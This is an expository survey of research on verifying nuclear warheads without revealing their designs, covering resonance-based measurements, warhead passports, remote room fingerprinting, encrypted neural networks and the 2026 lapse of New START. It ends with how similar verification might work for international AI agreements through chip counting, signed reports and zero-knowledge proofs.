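The genuine candidate was the reference item, measured again. Its score of 1.7 came mainly from day-to-day changes in the beam, so it reflects the stability of the equipment and does not measure how much two separately made warheads would differ. The experiment did not test a geometric hoax or a swap of one isotope for another of the same element. It showed that the method can detect missing uranium-238, which is the basic effect the other claims rely on.

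### Scaling up to realistic objects

Each measurement took about an hour, but the targets were thin. In published models of real warheads, the beam passes through several times as much material, and the lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. With the same equipment, measuring most realistic objects would take hundreds or thousands of times as long.

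Vavrek and colleagues propose a commercial accelerator with 200 times the beam current and 30 detectors instead of three. They estimate that the facility would cost about $5 million and could detect a lead substitute in 15 to 20 minutes per direction in one uranium model, and in about five hours in the most difficult plutonium model. They expect measuring several lines at once to shorten these times.

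These estimates seem to count only the time when the detectors are able to record. In an appendix, the researchers calculate that the stronger beam would leave the detectors unable to record about 90% of the time, which could make the actual measurements roughly ten times longer. More detectors, better shielding or faster electronics could reduce some of this added time. A hoax made of reactor-grade plutonium would also be harder to detect than the lead hoax on which the estimates are based.

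### Why this is not zero-knowledge

The MIT spectrum depends on the actual object and foil, so an inspector could not produce it with a random-number generator, as they could the flat image in the Princeton protocol. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not zero-knowledge and that it is uncertain how much the method keeps secret.

One weakness is that an isotope has several lines. Suppose a second uranium line is half as strong as the first, in both the object and a thin foil, and the beam carries a million photons there too. If the object lets through 60% at the first line, it lets through about 77.5% at the second, the square root of 0.6. The foil responds half as well, so the second count is about 387. Without the object, the first count would have been twice the second. The actual ratio is 1.55, which is 77.5% of 2, so the inspector can work out how much the object lets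 through without knowing anything about the foil.

Real foils are thick enough to complicate the calculation, but Vavrek and colleagues accept that it may be possible. To prevent it, they propose adding encryption plates, further layers of warhead material placed in the beam in front of the object, whose thickness the inspector doesn't know. If the plates let through 50% at the first line, the plates and object together let through 30%, and the two-line calculation gives only that combined figure. The inspector can infer only that the object alone lets through between 30% and 100%. This sets an upper limit on how much uranium the object contains, which is useless if the limit is high enough. With the plates in place, the foil's thickness would no longer need to be secret, so the inspector could examine the foil for tampering.

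The plates also weaken the beam, and the researchers left them out of the experiment to get more counts. The 2018 results are therefore evidence that the method detects hoaxes, but its secrecy is still supported only by calculations. The smooth background under the lines might also contain information. The close match between uranium and lead suggests that this background reveals little about which heavy metal is present, but the researchers had not yet analysed it fully. They were developing a digitiser that would keep only one line for each isotope and so act as a very simple information barrier.

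Danagoulian told MIT News that "you can't hack the laws of nature". That is true of the foil, but the detectors and digitisers are electronic and could still be hacked. The foil encrypts the signal before the detectors measure it, so a hidden memory chip would capture only masked data, and the host has much less to fear from the equipment. The inspector still has to trust the equipment to report the counts correctly.

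### Neutron resonances and a metal negative

The foil complicates the measurement, but it is needed because detectors cannot resolve such narrow lines in a photon beam. Slow neutrons avoid this problem. Plutonium and uranium isotopes strongly absorb neutrons at certain energies of a few electronvolts, and an instrument can determine a neutron's energy from how long it takes to reach the detector. A 5 eV neutron, for example, covers five metres in about 161 microseconds. If the source emits neutrons in short pulses, the arrival times give the energies accurately enough to show the absorption directly.

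Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in a paper also called *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, combined this measurement with a physical mask. They published a journal version in March 2018. The mask is thinner where the plutonium component is thicker, so that every neutron passes through the same total thickness. If the agreed total is 5 cm and the beam crosses 1 cm of plutonium at some point, the mask is 4 cm thick there. The mask serves the same purpose as the Princeton preload, but the negative is made of metal instead of bubbles.

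In simulations, the component and its mask together produced an image statistically identical to that of a flat plate. Neither image was uniform, because some neutrons scattered into the detector. Replacing weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium changed the spectrum so much that 100,000 neutrons would be enough to detect the substitution at five standard deviations. The researchers calculated that a research reactor could supply these neutrons in a fraction of a second and a compact accelerator in about 12 seconds.

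The mask hides the shape, and an extra plate of unknown composition hides the mixture of isotopes. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated three combinations of a 5 cm thickness for the component and mask with a 2 cm plate:

| Plutonium-239 in component and mask | Plutonium-239 in plate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 93.5% | 40.6% | 78.4% |
| 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 70.6% | 98% | 78.4% |

All three produced the same spectrum. The inspector can work out the average but cannot tell which combination produced it.

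Hecla and Danagoulian describe this as a physical zero-knowledge proof, which is a slight overstatement. With that plate, the inspector could still conclude that the component contained between about 70% and 93% plutonium-239. The host can use a thicker plate to widen that range until it is useless, but the inspector may still learn something. The comparison with a flat plate also simulated only as many neutrons as were needed to detect that particular hoax, and more neutrons might reveal small differences.

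Explosives are nearly opaque to these slow neutrons, so the host has to take the warhead apart first. In the proposed procedure, it does this behind curtains, in an area where nobody can bring in or remove objects. It puts the plutonium components in marked boxes and everything else in an unmarked one. The inspector then checks with a Geiger counter that nothing in the unmarked box is radioactive. The host must also line up the component and mask very precisely. Surveying equipment can align them to about 10 micrometres, but no public source gives the variation between real components.

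### A simpler filter and a laboratory test

The mask would be difficult to make, and the inspector would need a new one for each angle. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) replaces it with a stack of flat plates and uses a single non-imaging detector. As with the MIT foil, the host keeps the stack secret and leaves it in place while the inspector compares the reference item with the candidate. The host then changes the stack before the next angle.

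They tested the idea with an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, using molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes. Both metals have strong resonances between 1 and 200 eV. The reference item was a cylinder 50.8 mm across and 30 mm long, with 27 mm of molybdenum followed by 3 mm of tungsten. Each measurement took about five minutes.

To compare two spectra, the researchers calculated

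χ² = Σ (c₀,ᵢ − c₁,ᵢ)² / (c₀,ᵢ + c₁,ᵢ),

where c₀,ᵢ and c₁,ᵢ are the counts for the two objects in energy bin i. If the objects match, χ² should be close to the number of bins.

| Candidate | Angle | χ² / bins | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, half tungsten | 0° | 5,491 / 1,198 | 0.00 | Reject |
| Cylinder, 90% tungsten | 0° | 10,957 / 1,175 | 0.00 | Reject |
| Box with the same layers | 0° | 1,196 / 1,216 | 0.42 | Accept |
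| Box with the same layers | 45° | 1,532 / 1,225 | 0.00 | Reject |
| Box with the same layers | 90° | 1,823 / 1,245 | 0.00 | Reject |
| Matching cylinder | 0° | 1,140 / 1,218 | 0.94 | Accept |
| Matching cylinder | 45° | 1,124 / 1,224 | 0.98 | Accept |
| Matching cylinder | 90° | 1,234 / 1,245 | 0.58 | Accept |

The most informative case is the box, which was wider than the beam and had the same layers as the cylinder, so the two were indistinguishable from the front. Turning them revealed the difference, as the theory predicted. The matching cylinder passed even though the researchers had removed and replaced the objects and filters between measurements and had to restart the accelerator once.

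The isotopic hoaxes were easier to detect than a change in plutonium grade would be, because the share of tungsten rose from 10% to at least 50%. Engel and Danagoulian used a computer model to relate the results to plutonium, and found that two five-minute measurements could detect reactor-grade material or a change in size of about 2 mm. Detecting a change of 0.1 mm, which is 20 times smaller, would take about 400 times as many neutrons, because the noise falls only with the square root of the count.

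Turning the object isn't always enough either, because two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii could look the same from every angle if the beam always passed through the centre. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector also shift the object sideways by a random amount. They had not yet proved that no other combination of elements could imitate the plutonium spectrum.

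They were more cautious about secrecy than the 2017 paper and stated that they did not claim a zero-knowledge proof. They aimed to protect most of the useful information. They calculated that, with a plutonium filter of about 1.8 kg, the inspector could conclude only that the component's mass lay between zero and several times what a bare sphere needs for a chain reaction. The spectrum could still reveal an unexpected element, so the host could add samples of every element with resonances in the measured range to the filter.

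For the electronics, they suggest a random choice like those in earlier proposals. The inspector brings n copies of the equipment, the host takes apart all but two, and both sides use the remaining two interchangeably. An inspector who had rigged two copies would escape detection with probability 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies.

### CONFIDANTE

Sandia's imager needs no beam because it detects the neutrons that plutonium emits spontaneously. Marleau and Brubaker describe it in *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System*. A detector with one or a few pixels sits inside a rotating cylinder that has a pattern of open and blocked areas. As the cylinder turns, different parts of the object come into view, so the count rate rises and falls. A computer would normally turn this sequence of counts into an image.

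CONFIDANTE prevents the image from forming. Two items stand on opposite sides of the detector, and the cylinder's mask pattern is anti-symmetric, with a blocked area opposite each open one. Whenever the mask hides part of one item, it exposes the matching part of the other. Suppose the two matching parts each contribute 100 counts when exposed. The detector records 100 counts whichever part is exposed, so the rate stays constant as the cylinder turns. If the second item's part contributes only 60, the total alternates between 100 and 60.

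The inspector therefore needs only a device that sounds an alarm when the count falls outside agreed limits. The host doesn't have to prepare a preload or measure the items beforehand. The reference item must be present, as in the Princeton protocol. The two items must also line up with each other and the mask, or a genuine pair could set off the alarm.

Marleau, Schuster and Krentz-Wee presented an early version of the system in *Proof of Concept Demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (2018). Sweany and colleagues later found that, over twenty laboratory trials, the alarm rate for matching items agreed with the model's predictions to within the uncertainties. They judged the alarm rate for non-matching items high enough to encourage compliance, which is a weaker claim than near-certain detection.

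They also claim to protect only the geometry. A constant count rate hides the shape, but the rate presumably still depends on how many neutrons the items emit. Vavrek and colleagues pointed out that the Sandia group had not shown that its method could detect a hoax containing another neutron source of similar shape and strength. Uranium is also harder to inspect this way, because it emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium.

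### Comparing the methods

The table includes TRIS, Sandia's electronic template system, as an example of the older approach.

| Method | Soundness | Secrecy | Equipment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS | Identifies weapon types, if the inspector trusts the electronics | Depends on the information barrier and a stored secret template | Gamma-ray detector and two computers | Tests on real weapons and components |
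| Preloaded bubble detectors | Detects changes in shape and metal, but 14 MeV neutrons barely separate heavy isotopes | Close to zero-knowledge if the preloads and alignment are accurate | Neutron generator and non-electronic detectors | Philippe and colleagues tested steel and aluminium cubes |
| Resonance fluorescence with a secret foil | Strong on isotopes, with geometry untested in the laboratory | Masks the object, but several lines may reveal it unless the host adds plates | Electron accelerator and germanium detectors | Vavrek and colleagues tested depleted uranium against lead |
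| Neutron resonances with a shaped mask | Detects the wrong isotopes in simulations | Image matches a flat plate, while the isotopic mixture stays within a range | Pulsed neutron source, imaging detector and precise mask | Hecla and Danagoulian used simulations only |
| Neutron resonances with a flat filter | Detects the wrong composition, and the wrong shape after rotation | Protects most useful information, with no claim of zero-knowledge | Pulsed neutron source and one detector | Engel and Danagoulian tested molybdenum and tungsten |
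| CONFIDANTE | Detects differences in the pattern of neutron emission, but perhaps not a well-matched source | Protects geometry | Rotating mask and a simple detector, with no beam | Sweany and colleagues ran twenty laboratory trials |

The newer methods that identify isotopes best also record the most detailed data, so the host has more to mask. The bubble detectors record the least data and are the worst at identifying isotopes.

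Engel and Danagoulian thought it might be possible to combine the advantages by using neutron resonances with preloaded, non-electronic detectors. One obstacle is that their measurement depends on each neutron's arrival time, which bubble detectors do not record. The equipment would therefore have to select neutrons by energy before they reached the detectors. For a different purpose, the two researchers had already described a rotating shutter, synchronised with the source, that lets through only neutrons in a chosen energy range.

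## Warhead verification after the laboratory experiments, 2019 to 2026

As far as the published record shows, nobody has tried a zero-knowledge or physically encrypted inspection on a real warhead, and no treaty has adopted one. The laboratory tests used stand-ins such as steel cubes, depleted uranium and tungsten. Official exercises have concentrated on procedures. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which includes countries with and without nuclear weapons, has worked for more than a decade on ways to monitor and inspect weapons facilities. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) reports that the partnership tests these methods in notional exercises, where participants work through an imaginary inspection.

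Meanwhile, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired, and several research groups turned to verification methods that do not measure the warhead.

### The end of New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had counted the other's re-entry vehicles for more than five years. The treaty's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia also stopped exchanging the data the treaty required.

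Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argues that an extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty left out Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has refused to join such a treaty, and Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

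The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that early talks were needed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Nearly eight months later, the talks had not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said he expected any negotiation to be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

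On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). A week later, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that nobody had yet planned separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks (Bashinform, *Ушаков*, 2026). In December, Daryl Kimball confirmed that there were still no negotiations (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

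### Checks that need less access

A zero-knowledge measurement hides the warhead's design, but inspectors still have to enter a weapons site and set up equipment next to a warhead. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) puts direct access to a warhead at the top of its scale of intrusiveness. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, points out that inspection rights are reciprocal, so the American air force and navy must accept whatever the United States demands at Russian bases, and they will object to anything that slows their operations too much.

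The study, funded by the State Department, gives negotiators a list of measures graded by intrusiveness. Most of the on-site measures collect data from the equipment that moves and guards warheads. Even checking whether a container holds a warhead counts as highly intrusive.

*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a device without electronics for testing containers, or places such as dismantlement bays. Neutrons change how the sensor responds to light. That response also depends on an internal structure too irregular to copy, so a host would struggle to substitute a doctored duplicate. Engineers call such an object a physical unclonable function.

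### A passport for each warhead

Pomper and colleagues build their menu around a digital tracking system. Perry and Zhukov describe its cryptography in their 2025 paper. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records. The host adds a record whenever it moves, services or dismantles the warhead, noting the time, place, operation and people responsible. The record also identifies the secondary stage and the components that wear out, such as the tritium supply and battery.

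The host sends the inspector a commitment instead of the record. To make it, the host combines each field with a secret random number and hashes the result. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the commitment, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The host can later reveal one field, such as the location, together with a few neighbouring hashes (four for a record with 16 fields). The inspector recalculates the commitment from these without seeing the other fields.

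Every record also contains the final hash of the previous record. If the host altered an old record, its hash would no longer match the one in the next record. But the host hides this link along with the other fields, so the inspector receives a stream of hashes and cannot tell which ones belong to the same warhead.

The United States and Russia would each suspect a hash function that the other had chosen. The system therefore uses an American one, SHA-256, and a Russian one, GOST R 34.11-94, and places the two results side by side. To swap one record for another, a cheat would need two records that produce the same hash under both functions. Using two functions does not strengthen secrecy in the same way, because the inspector receives both results, and a flaw that exposed the input to either function would be enough to reveal the field.

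With each commitment, the host sends a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the inspector can check without asking any questions. It shows that the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules, without revealing either record. For instance, time must move forward, a journey must take a plausible number of hours, and dismantlement must happen at an agreed site. The proofs depend on shared parameters created beforehand. Anyone who knew the random numbers behind those parameters could forge proofs, so the two sides would have to generate the parameters jointly.

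Perry and Zhukov give the example of a warhead at the Pantex plant. The United States sends one commitment when it marks the warhead inactive and another when maintenance is finished. Later, Russia picks the second commitment and asks for the location, the operation and the link to the previous record. Russia learns from the answer that maintenance took place at Pantex. It can also infer that the warhead was already inactive and at Pantex in the previous record, because the rules allow nothing else. A challenge can reveal more than the fields the inspector asks for, so a cautious host would want to limit the number of challenges.

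The system also allows for accidents. If a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours and the journey takes longer than the rules allow, Russia cannot prove that the journey was normal. Instead, it proves that it is declaring an exception and reveals the reason. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

In tests on a rented server, the host took about 37 minutes to produce each proof, and the inspector checked it in about 23 milliseconds. Perry and Zhukov calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would require the inspector to store only 22.3 GB of data. At that rate, the host would need about 260 such servers running day and night, which a nuclear-armed state could easily afford. Producing the proofs could be much faster with a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, since one such function needs at least 110 times fewer steps than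 SHA-256.

Each proof covers one update, so the proofs alone do not show that a country is below a limit of, say, 1,550 warheads. Perry and Zhukov intend the commitments to hide even the number of warheads. To check a limit, the inspector would have to open enough links to count the passports, or the two sides would need another proof that covered all the passports together.

### What the records leave out

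A host that owns 1,000 warheads could create passports for only 950 and hide the other 50. All its proofs would be valid, and it could answer every challenge correctly. Random challenges would not reveal the hidden warheads, because the inspector can choose only from records the host has sent. The inspector also cannot tell from a record whether the object at the stated location is a warhead.

Perry and Zhukov would take the data from the two countries' existing inventory systems, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. They argue that both countries have good reasons to keep these accurate, because mistakes could lead to lost or stolen weapons and foreign intelligence might notice a false inventory. Their argument is convincing for the list that a country uses to manage its own weapons, but less so for the data it commits to under a treaty. A cheating host with 1,000 warheads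 could keep an accurate list of them all and leave 50 out of the treaty data. Both cheating scenarios that Pomper and colleagues analyse involve undeclared warheads.

Commitments are much more useful when the inspector has independent evidence. Suppose an American satellite photographs a convoy leaving a Russian depot. The United States can ask Russia to open its records from around that time, which Russia had to commit to before it knew what the satellite had seen. An inspector who found a warhead during a site visit could ask for its passport, and a warhead without one would be a violation. Perry and Zhukov accept that their system would have to work alongside inspections and other monitoring.

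The team based the rules on discussions with retired American officials who had worked with both inventory systems, and has demonstrated a prototype to the State Department. The institutions it lists as consulted are all American, so this is better evidence that the system suits the United States than that Russia would accept it.

### Watching a sealed room by radio

Warheads in long-term storage are easier to monitor because nothing about them should change. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues demonstrated a way for an inspector in another country to check that nobody has disturbed a sealed room. The group included Glaser and Barak, two of the warhead protocol's inventors.

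One antenna sends radio waves into the room, and another records them after they bounce off the walls and contents. The recording is a kind of fingerprint of the room. If the fingerprint were always the same, the host could record it once and keep sending that recording. In the Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer*, Johannes Tobisch compares this to holding a photo in front of a security camera. The room therefore also contains 20 motorized metal mirrors, and each combination of mirror angles produces a different fingerprint.

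The inspector visits once to install the equipment. Before leaving, they measure the fingerprints for a long list of randomly chosen mirror settings, which they keep secret from the host. Once the room is sealed, the inspector sends settings from the list, and the host must return each measurement within a short time. The inspector compares it with the original and never uses that setting again. The time between requests has to be short, perhaps about a minute, so that the host cannot tamper with the room and put everything back. The inspector can fill the gaps with other random settings. They cannot check the replies to these, but the host does not know which replies can be checked.

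The length of the visit limits the number of real checks. Each measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so preparing ten years of hourly real checks would require measuring nearly 88,000 settings, which would take about ten hours. Preparing a real check for every minute of the same period would take more than three weeks.

The researchers built a prototype in a six-metre steel container in Bochum, Germany, with empty steel drums as its contents. They measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 GHz and calculated the difference between two fingerprints as

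d = √Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the signal strengths at frequency i. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the undisturbed container varied slightly. The researchers treated anything more than three standard deviations above the average variation as a detectable change. Moving one drum by about 1 mm was enough to cross this threshold, and moving it 7.5 mm changed the signal as much as taking it away.

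A host might try to measure the fingerprint for every possible setting before removing anything. Each mirror has 200 positions, but nearby positions give similar results, so Tobisch and colleagues count only eight as distinct. Twenty mirrors still have 8²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, which would take some 15 billion years to measure.

Training a neural network to predict the fingerprints is more practical. A network trained on about a million measurements could not fool the inspector when the system used 16 or more mirrors. But the researchers estimated that 11 million measurements, which would take about eight weeks, would be enough to break the 20-mirror system.

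Eight weeks is far too short for a treaty that lasts for years, especially as the equipment sits in the host's own building. Sending the host more requests does not solve this, because every honest reply gives it another measurement to train on. Adding mirrors should help, because Tobisch and colleagues found that the number of measurements needed grows as a power of the number of mirrors. The estimate for 16 mirrors was only 3 million measurements. If the trend between 16 and 20 mirrors continued, 40 mirrors would require about 600 million, or nearly eight years. That is a long extrapolation, and better prediction methods would shorten the time.

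The test also lasted only four weeks, in a container kept indoors. Real warheads need their tritium and batteries replaced, and the inspector would probably have to return and prepare a new list each time the host opened the room for this maintenance. The fingerprint doesn't show what was in the room at the start, so it would have worked equally well for real warheads or the empty drums used in the test. Tobisch and colleagues suggest that the method could also protect artwork, currency and data centres.

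### Neural networks on encrypted measurements

A neural network could also compare a candidate warhead with the reference. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, applied one to simulated measurements of nuclear resonance fluorescence, the process that the MIT group used. Their Siamese network processes both measurements in the same way and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. It learns to compare objects in general, without having to memorise the spectrum of a particular warhead.

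The MIT group masks the signal with a foil before it reaches the detectors. In the Romanian proposal, the detectors record the warhead's spectrum directly, and the host then encrypts the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the network can compare the two warheads without exposing either spectrum.

Turturica and Iancu developed the network on 100 randomly generated objects and variations of them, then tested it on 32 pairs based on a published model of a Soviet warhead. The hoaxes included reactor-grade plutonium and components of the wrong shape. The network classified 30 of the 32 pairs correctly (93.8%).

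That test used unencrypted data. The encryption software could handle only small numbers, so the encrypted version had to use a much simpler network, which used one detector's measurement of one point on the object. This network was right every time on unencrypted test data, but its accuracy fell to 93.4% on encrypted data because the encryption adds noise.

The network's 6% error rate is lower than the even odds in the marble game, but repeating the network's test may not help. The inspector can make a new random choice each time the marble game is repeated, while a network that misclassifies a particular hoax may do so every time. A host that could study the network might search for such a hoax. To prevent this, Turturica and Iancu would put an independent authority in charge of the network and limit both sides' access to it. Both sides would have to trust that authority, which the Princeton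 protocol does not require.

The inspector would also have to bring a warhead already known to be genuine, so the reference-warhead problem remains. Encryption protects the numbers that the host supplies but, like the passports, does not show that they came from the warhead. Test measurements by both sides would give some assurance that the equipment works, but the host owns it.

### Unfinished technology or absent demand

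Governments may have ignored these methods because the methods are not ready. Hecla and Danagoulian said in 2018 that their approach needed significant further research, and Turturica and Iancu wrote in 2023 that no complete protocol yet met all the requirements for authentication and security. Perry and Zhukov argue that the difficulty of verifying warheads without exposing secrets has so far prevented broader limits on nuclear arsenals.

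The end of New START suggests that politics mattered more than technology. The United States and Russia had both accepted and used the treaty's inspection system, but they did not restart inspections after the pandemic. Officials explaining why they had suspended the treaty or let it lapse cited Russia's tactical weapons, Ukraine and China, rather than the lack of a suitable detector.

The proposals for what might follow the Shenzhen meeting do not depend on warhead measurements either. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries notify one another of missile launches and that China set up a crisis communications centre. Much later, it suggests, all three could limit themselves to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It warns that this limit could become unstable without formal verification, but inspectors could check it by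 counting launchers, as they did under New START.

Verification technology would matter more if governments tried to limit tactical weapons. The United States estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these warheads. Many of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them can also carry conventional weapons, so counting launchers would reveal little. Gottemoeller notes that governments' interest in negotiating changed unexpectedly during the Cold War and could do so again. If it did, negotiators would have several prototypes, but none has been used to inspect real warheads for a treaty partner.

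That record is hard to build without political support, because only governments can provide real warheads for testing, and they have little reason to do so while no treaty is expected. Work on attribute systems also slowed when plans for inspecting Russia's plutonium store at Mayak came to nothing. Lack of demand is therefore the better explanation for why nobody has adopted these methods, and probably one reason they remain unfinished.

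## The first AI comparisons and the limits of digital proofs, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers began to ask how rival states could verify compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence. They looked for precedents in nuclear arms control, starting with the treaties that governments had signed. Prototypes for warhead inspection existed by then, but no treaty provided for their use.

### What a state might have to prove

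Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does this quickly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might adopt. A state might have to show that it tests its most powerful models for dangerous abilities, that it has stopped developing a model whose risks it cannot manage, or that it has disclosed how much computing a model required. The European Union's AI Act already singles out models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training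 is possible* (June 2026) that enforcing this threshold depends on developers reporting their own figures.

The host would want to hide the weights, the training methods and any private data. The weights are especially sensitive because anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately, whereas a thief who steals a warhead design still has to build the warhead. Harack, Trager and colleagues also assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

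### Baker's lessons from nuclear treaties

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of agreement: those that stop countries acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest inspection system for each kind had no known major failure, but some weaker earlier systems did badly. In Iraq, the IAEA inspected declared nuclear sites while a secret weapons programme operated in adjacent buildings. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers but still relied mainly on tips from intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

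Baker was cautiously optimistic about AI verification. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents, and states had overcome similar ones in nuclear arms control. But researchers would first need to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check AI chips, and governments would need to start early with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

Baker notes that states have let inspectors work near sensitive centrifuges, and near re-entry vehicles under soft covers. This suggests that states can tolerate inspectors close to their secrets. It is weaker evidence that AI inspections will work, because the inspectors of the covered vehicles only had to count objects, and counting covered chips would not show what they are computing.

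Counting chips would still be useful, and Baker describes how to do it. Every chip has a unique identifier, and the host reports where each one is. Inspectors then pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. The number of checks follows from the sampling formula used for warheads:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − M/N),

where P is the chance of finding a violation, M is the number of chips involved in it and N is the total number of chips. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, about 230 checks would give a 90% chance of discovering this. Baker deliberately considers a much harder case, with 10,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, which would take about 580,000 checks a year.

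Baker does not discuss information barriers or zero-knowledge inspection of warheads, and writes in an appendix that nuclear arms control "offers no obvious analogues to software or hardware-centered verification". That is largely true of the treaties, but the research on information barriers does offer an analogue. This research has not solved the problem of trust, which makes the first of Baker's preparations look harder.

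### Three ways to protect secrets during an inspection

Longer reports in 2024 and 2025 looked at how an AI inspection could protect the host's secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that an inspector could repeat part of the host's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. They call this "a tall order" and emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras without new inventions.

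They also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Sending text takes little capacity, but chips training a model together must keep exchanging large updates. For a model with 13 billion weights, one full update at two bytes per weight is 26 GB. The slow link would therefore allow inference but make it impractical to join many groups for a large training run. The inspector would need to examine the equipment, but not the host's code.

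Scher and Thiergart call another of their options "zero-knowledge", meaning only that sensitive information does not leak. In this option, a secure processor beside each AI chip compares the chip's memory with the work the host has declared. This is much closer to an information barrier than to the Princeton protocol, because the processor reads the secret and both sides have to trust it.

Baker, who also wrote the 2023 report, and colleagues propose combining six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Both sides would vet the external devices, and small computing clusters under joint physical protection could analyse confidential data. They expect that a determined state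 could get around the technical measures until much more research is done, so inspectors might at first have to rely mainly on people.

Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware in the host's data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for private computations. They think this could be ready within a few years. They also reject the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, pointing out that cryptography already secures the whole internet. But the internet is only a partial precedent, because when a browser connects securely to a bank, the cryptography confirms that the other computer holds the bank's key, but not what else that computer is doing.

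The nuclear comparisons that introduce these proposals concern inspections in general rather than measurements of warheads. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the IAEA, while Harack and colleagues cite civilian nuclear energy and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Like the warhead physicists, however, the designers of AI inspections need a device that both sides trust to handle the secret, unless the host can prove its claim without one.

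### Signed reports from trusted chips

A chip can provide one kind of digital evidence by signing messages with a private key, a secret number stored on the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. The chip could sign a hash of the code and weights it has loaded, and the inspector could compare that hash with the hash of an approved model without seeing the model.

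A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world measure how quickly a chip responds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km from the server. But if the host extracts the private key, it can put the key in another computer at the declared site and move the chip elsewhere.

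Some Nvidia chips already support a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Signing a report takes very little computing, but the inspector has to trust the chip's designer, its factory, the software that starts it and whatever protects the key. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so in an agreement between the United States and China, one side's inspectors would probably have to rely on chips designed by the other side's companies. The host also has reason to worry, because a chip that can record its work could leak it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips built for verification would take six to ten years.

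### Proving a computation without trusting the chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets the inspector check a calculation without trusting that the chip performed it correctly. The host first commits to the model's weights, then proves that those weights, applied to a particular input by an agreed procedure, produced a particular output. If the chip got the answer wrong, the host could not produce a valid proof. The inspector still has to trust the mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and the translation of the agreed procedure into equations.

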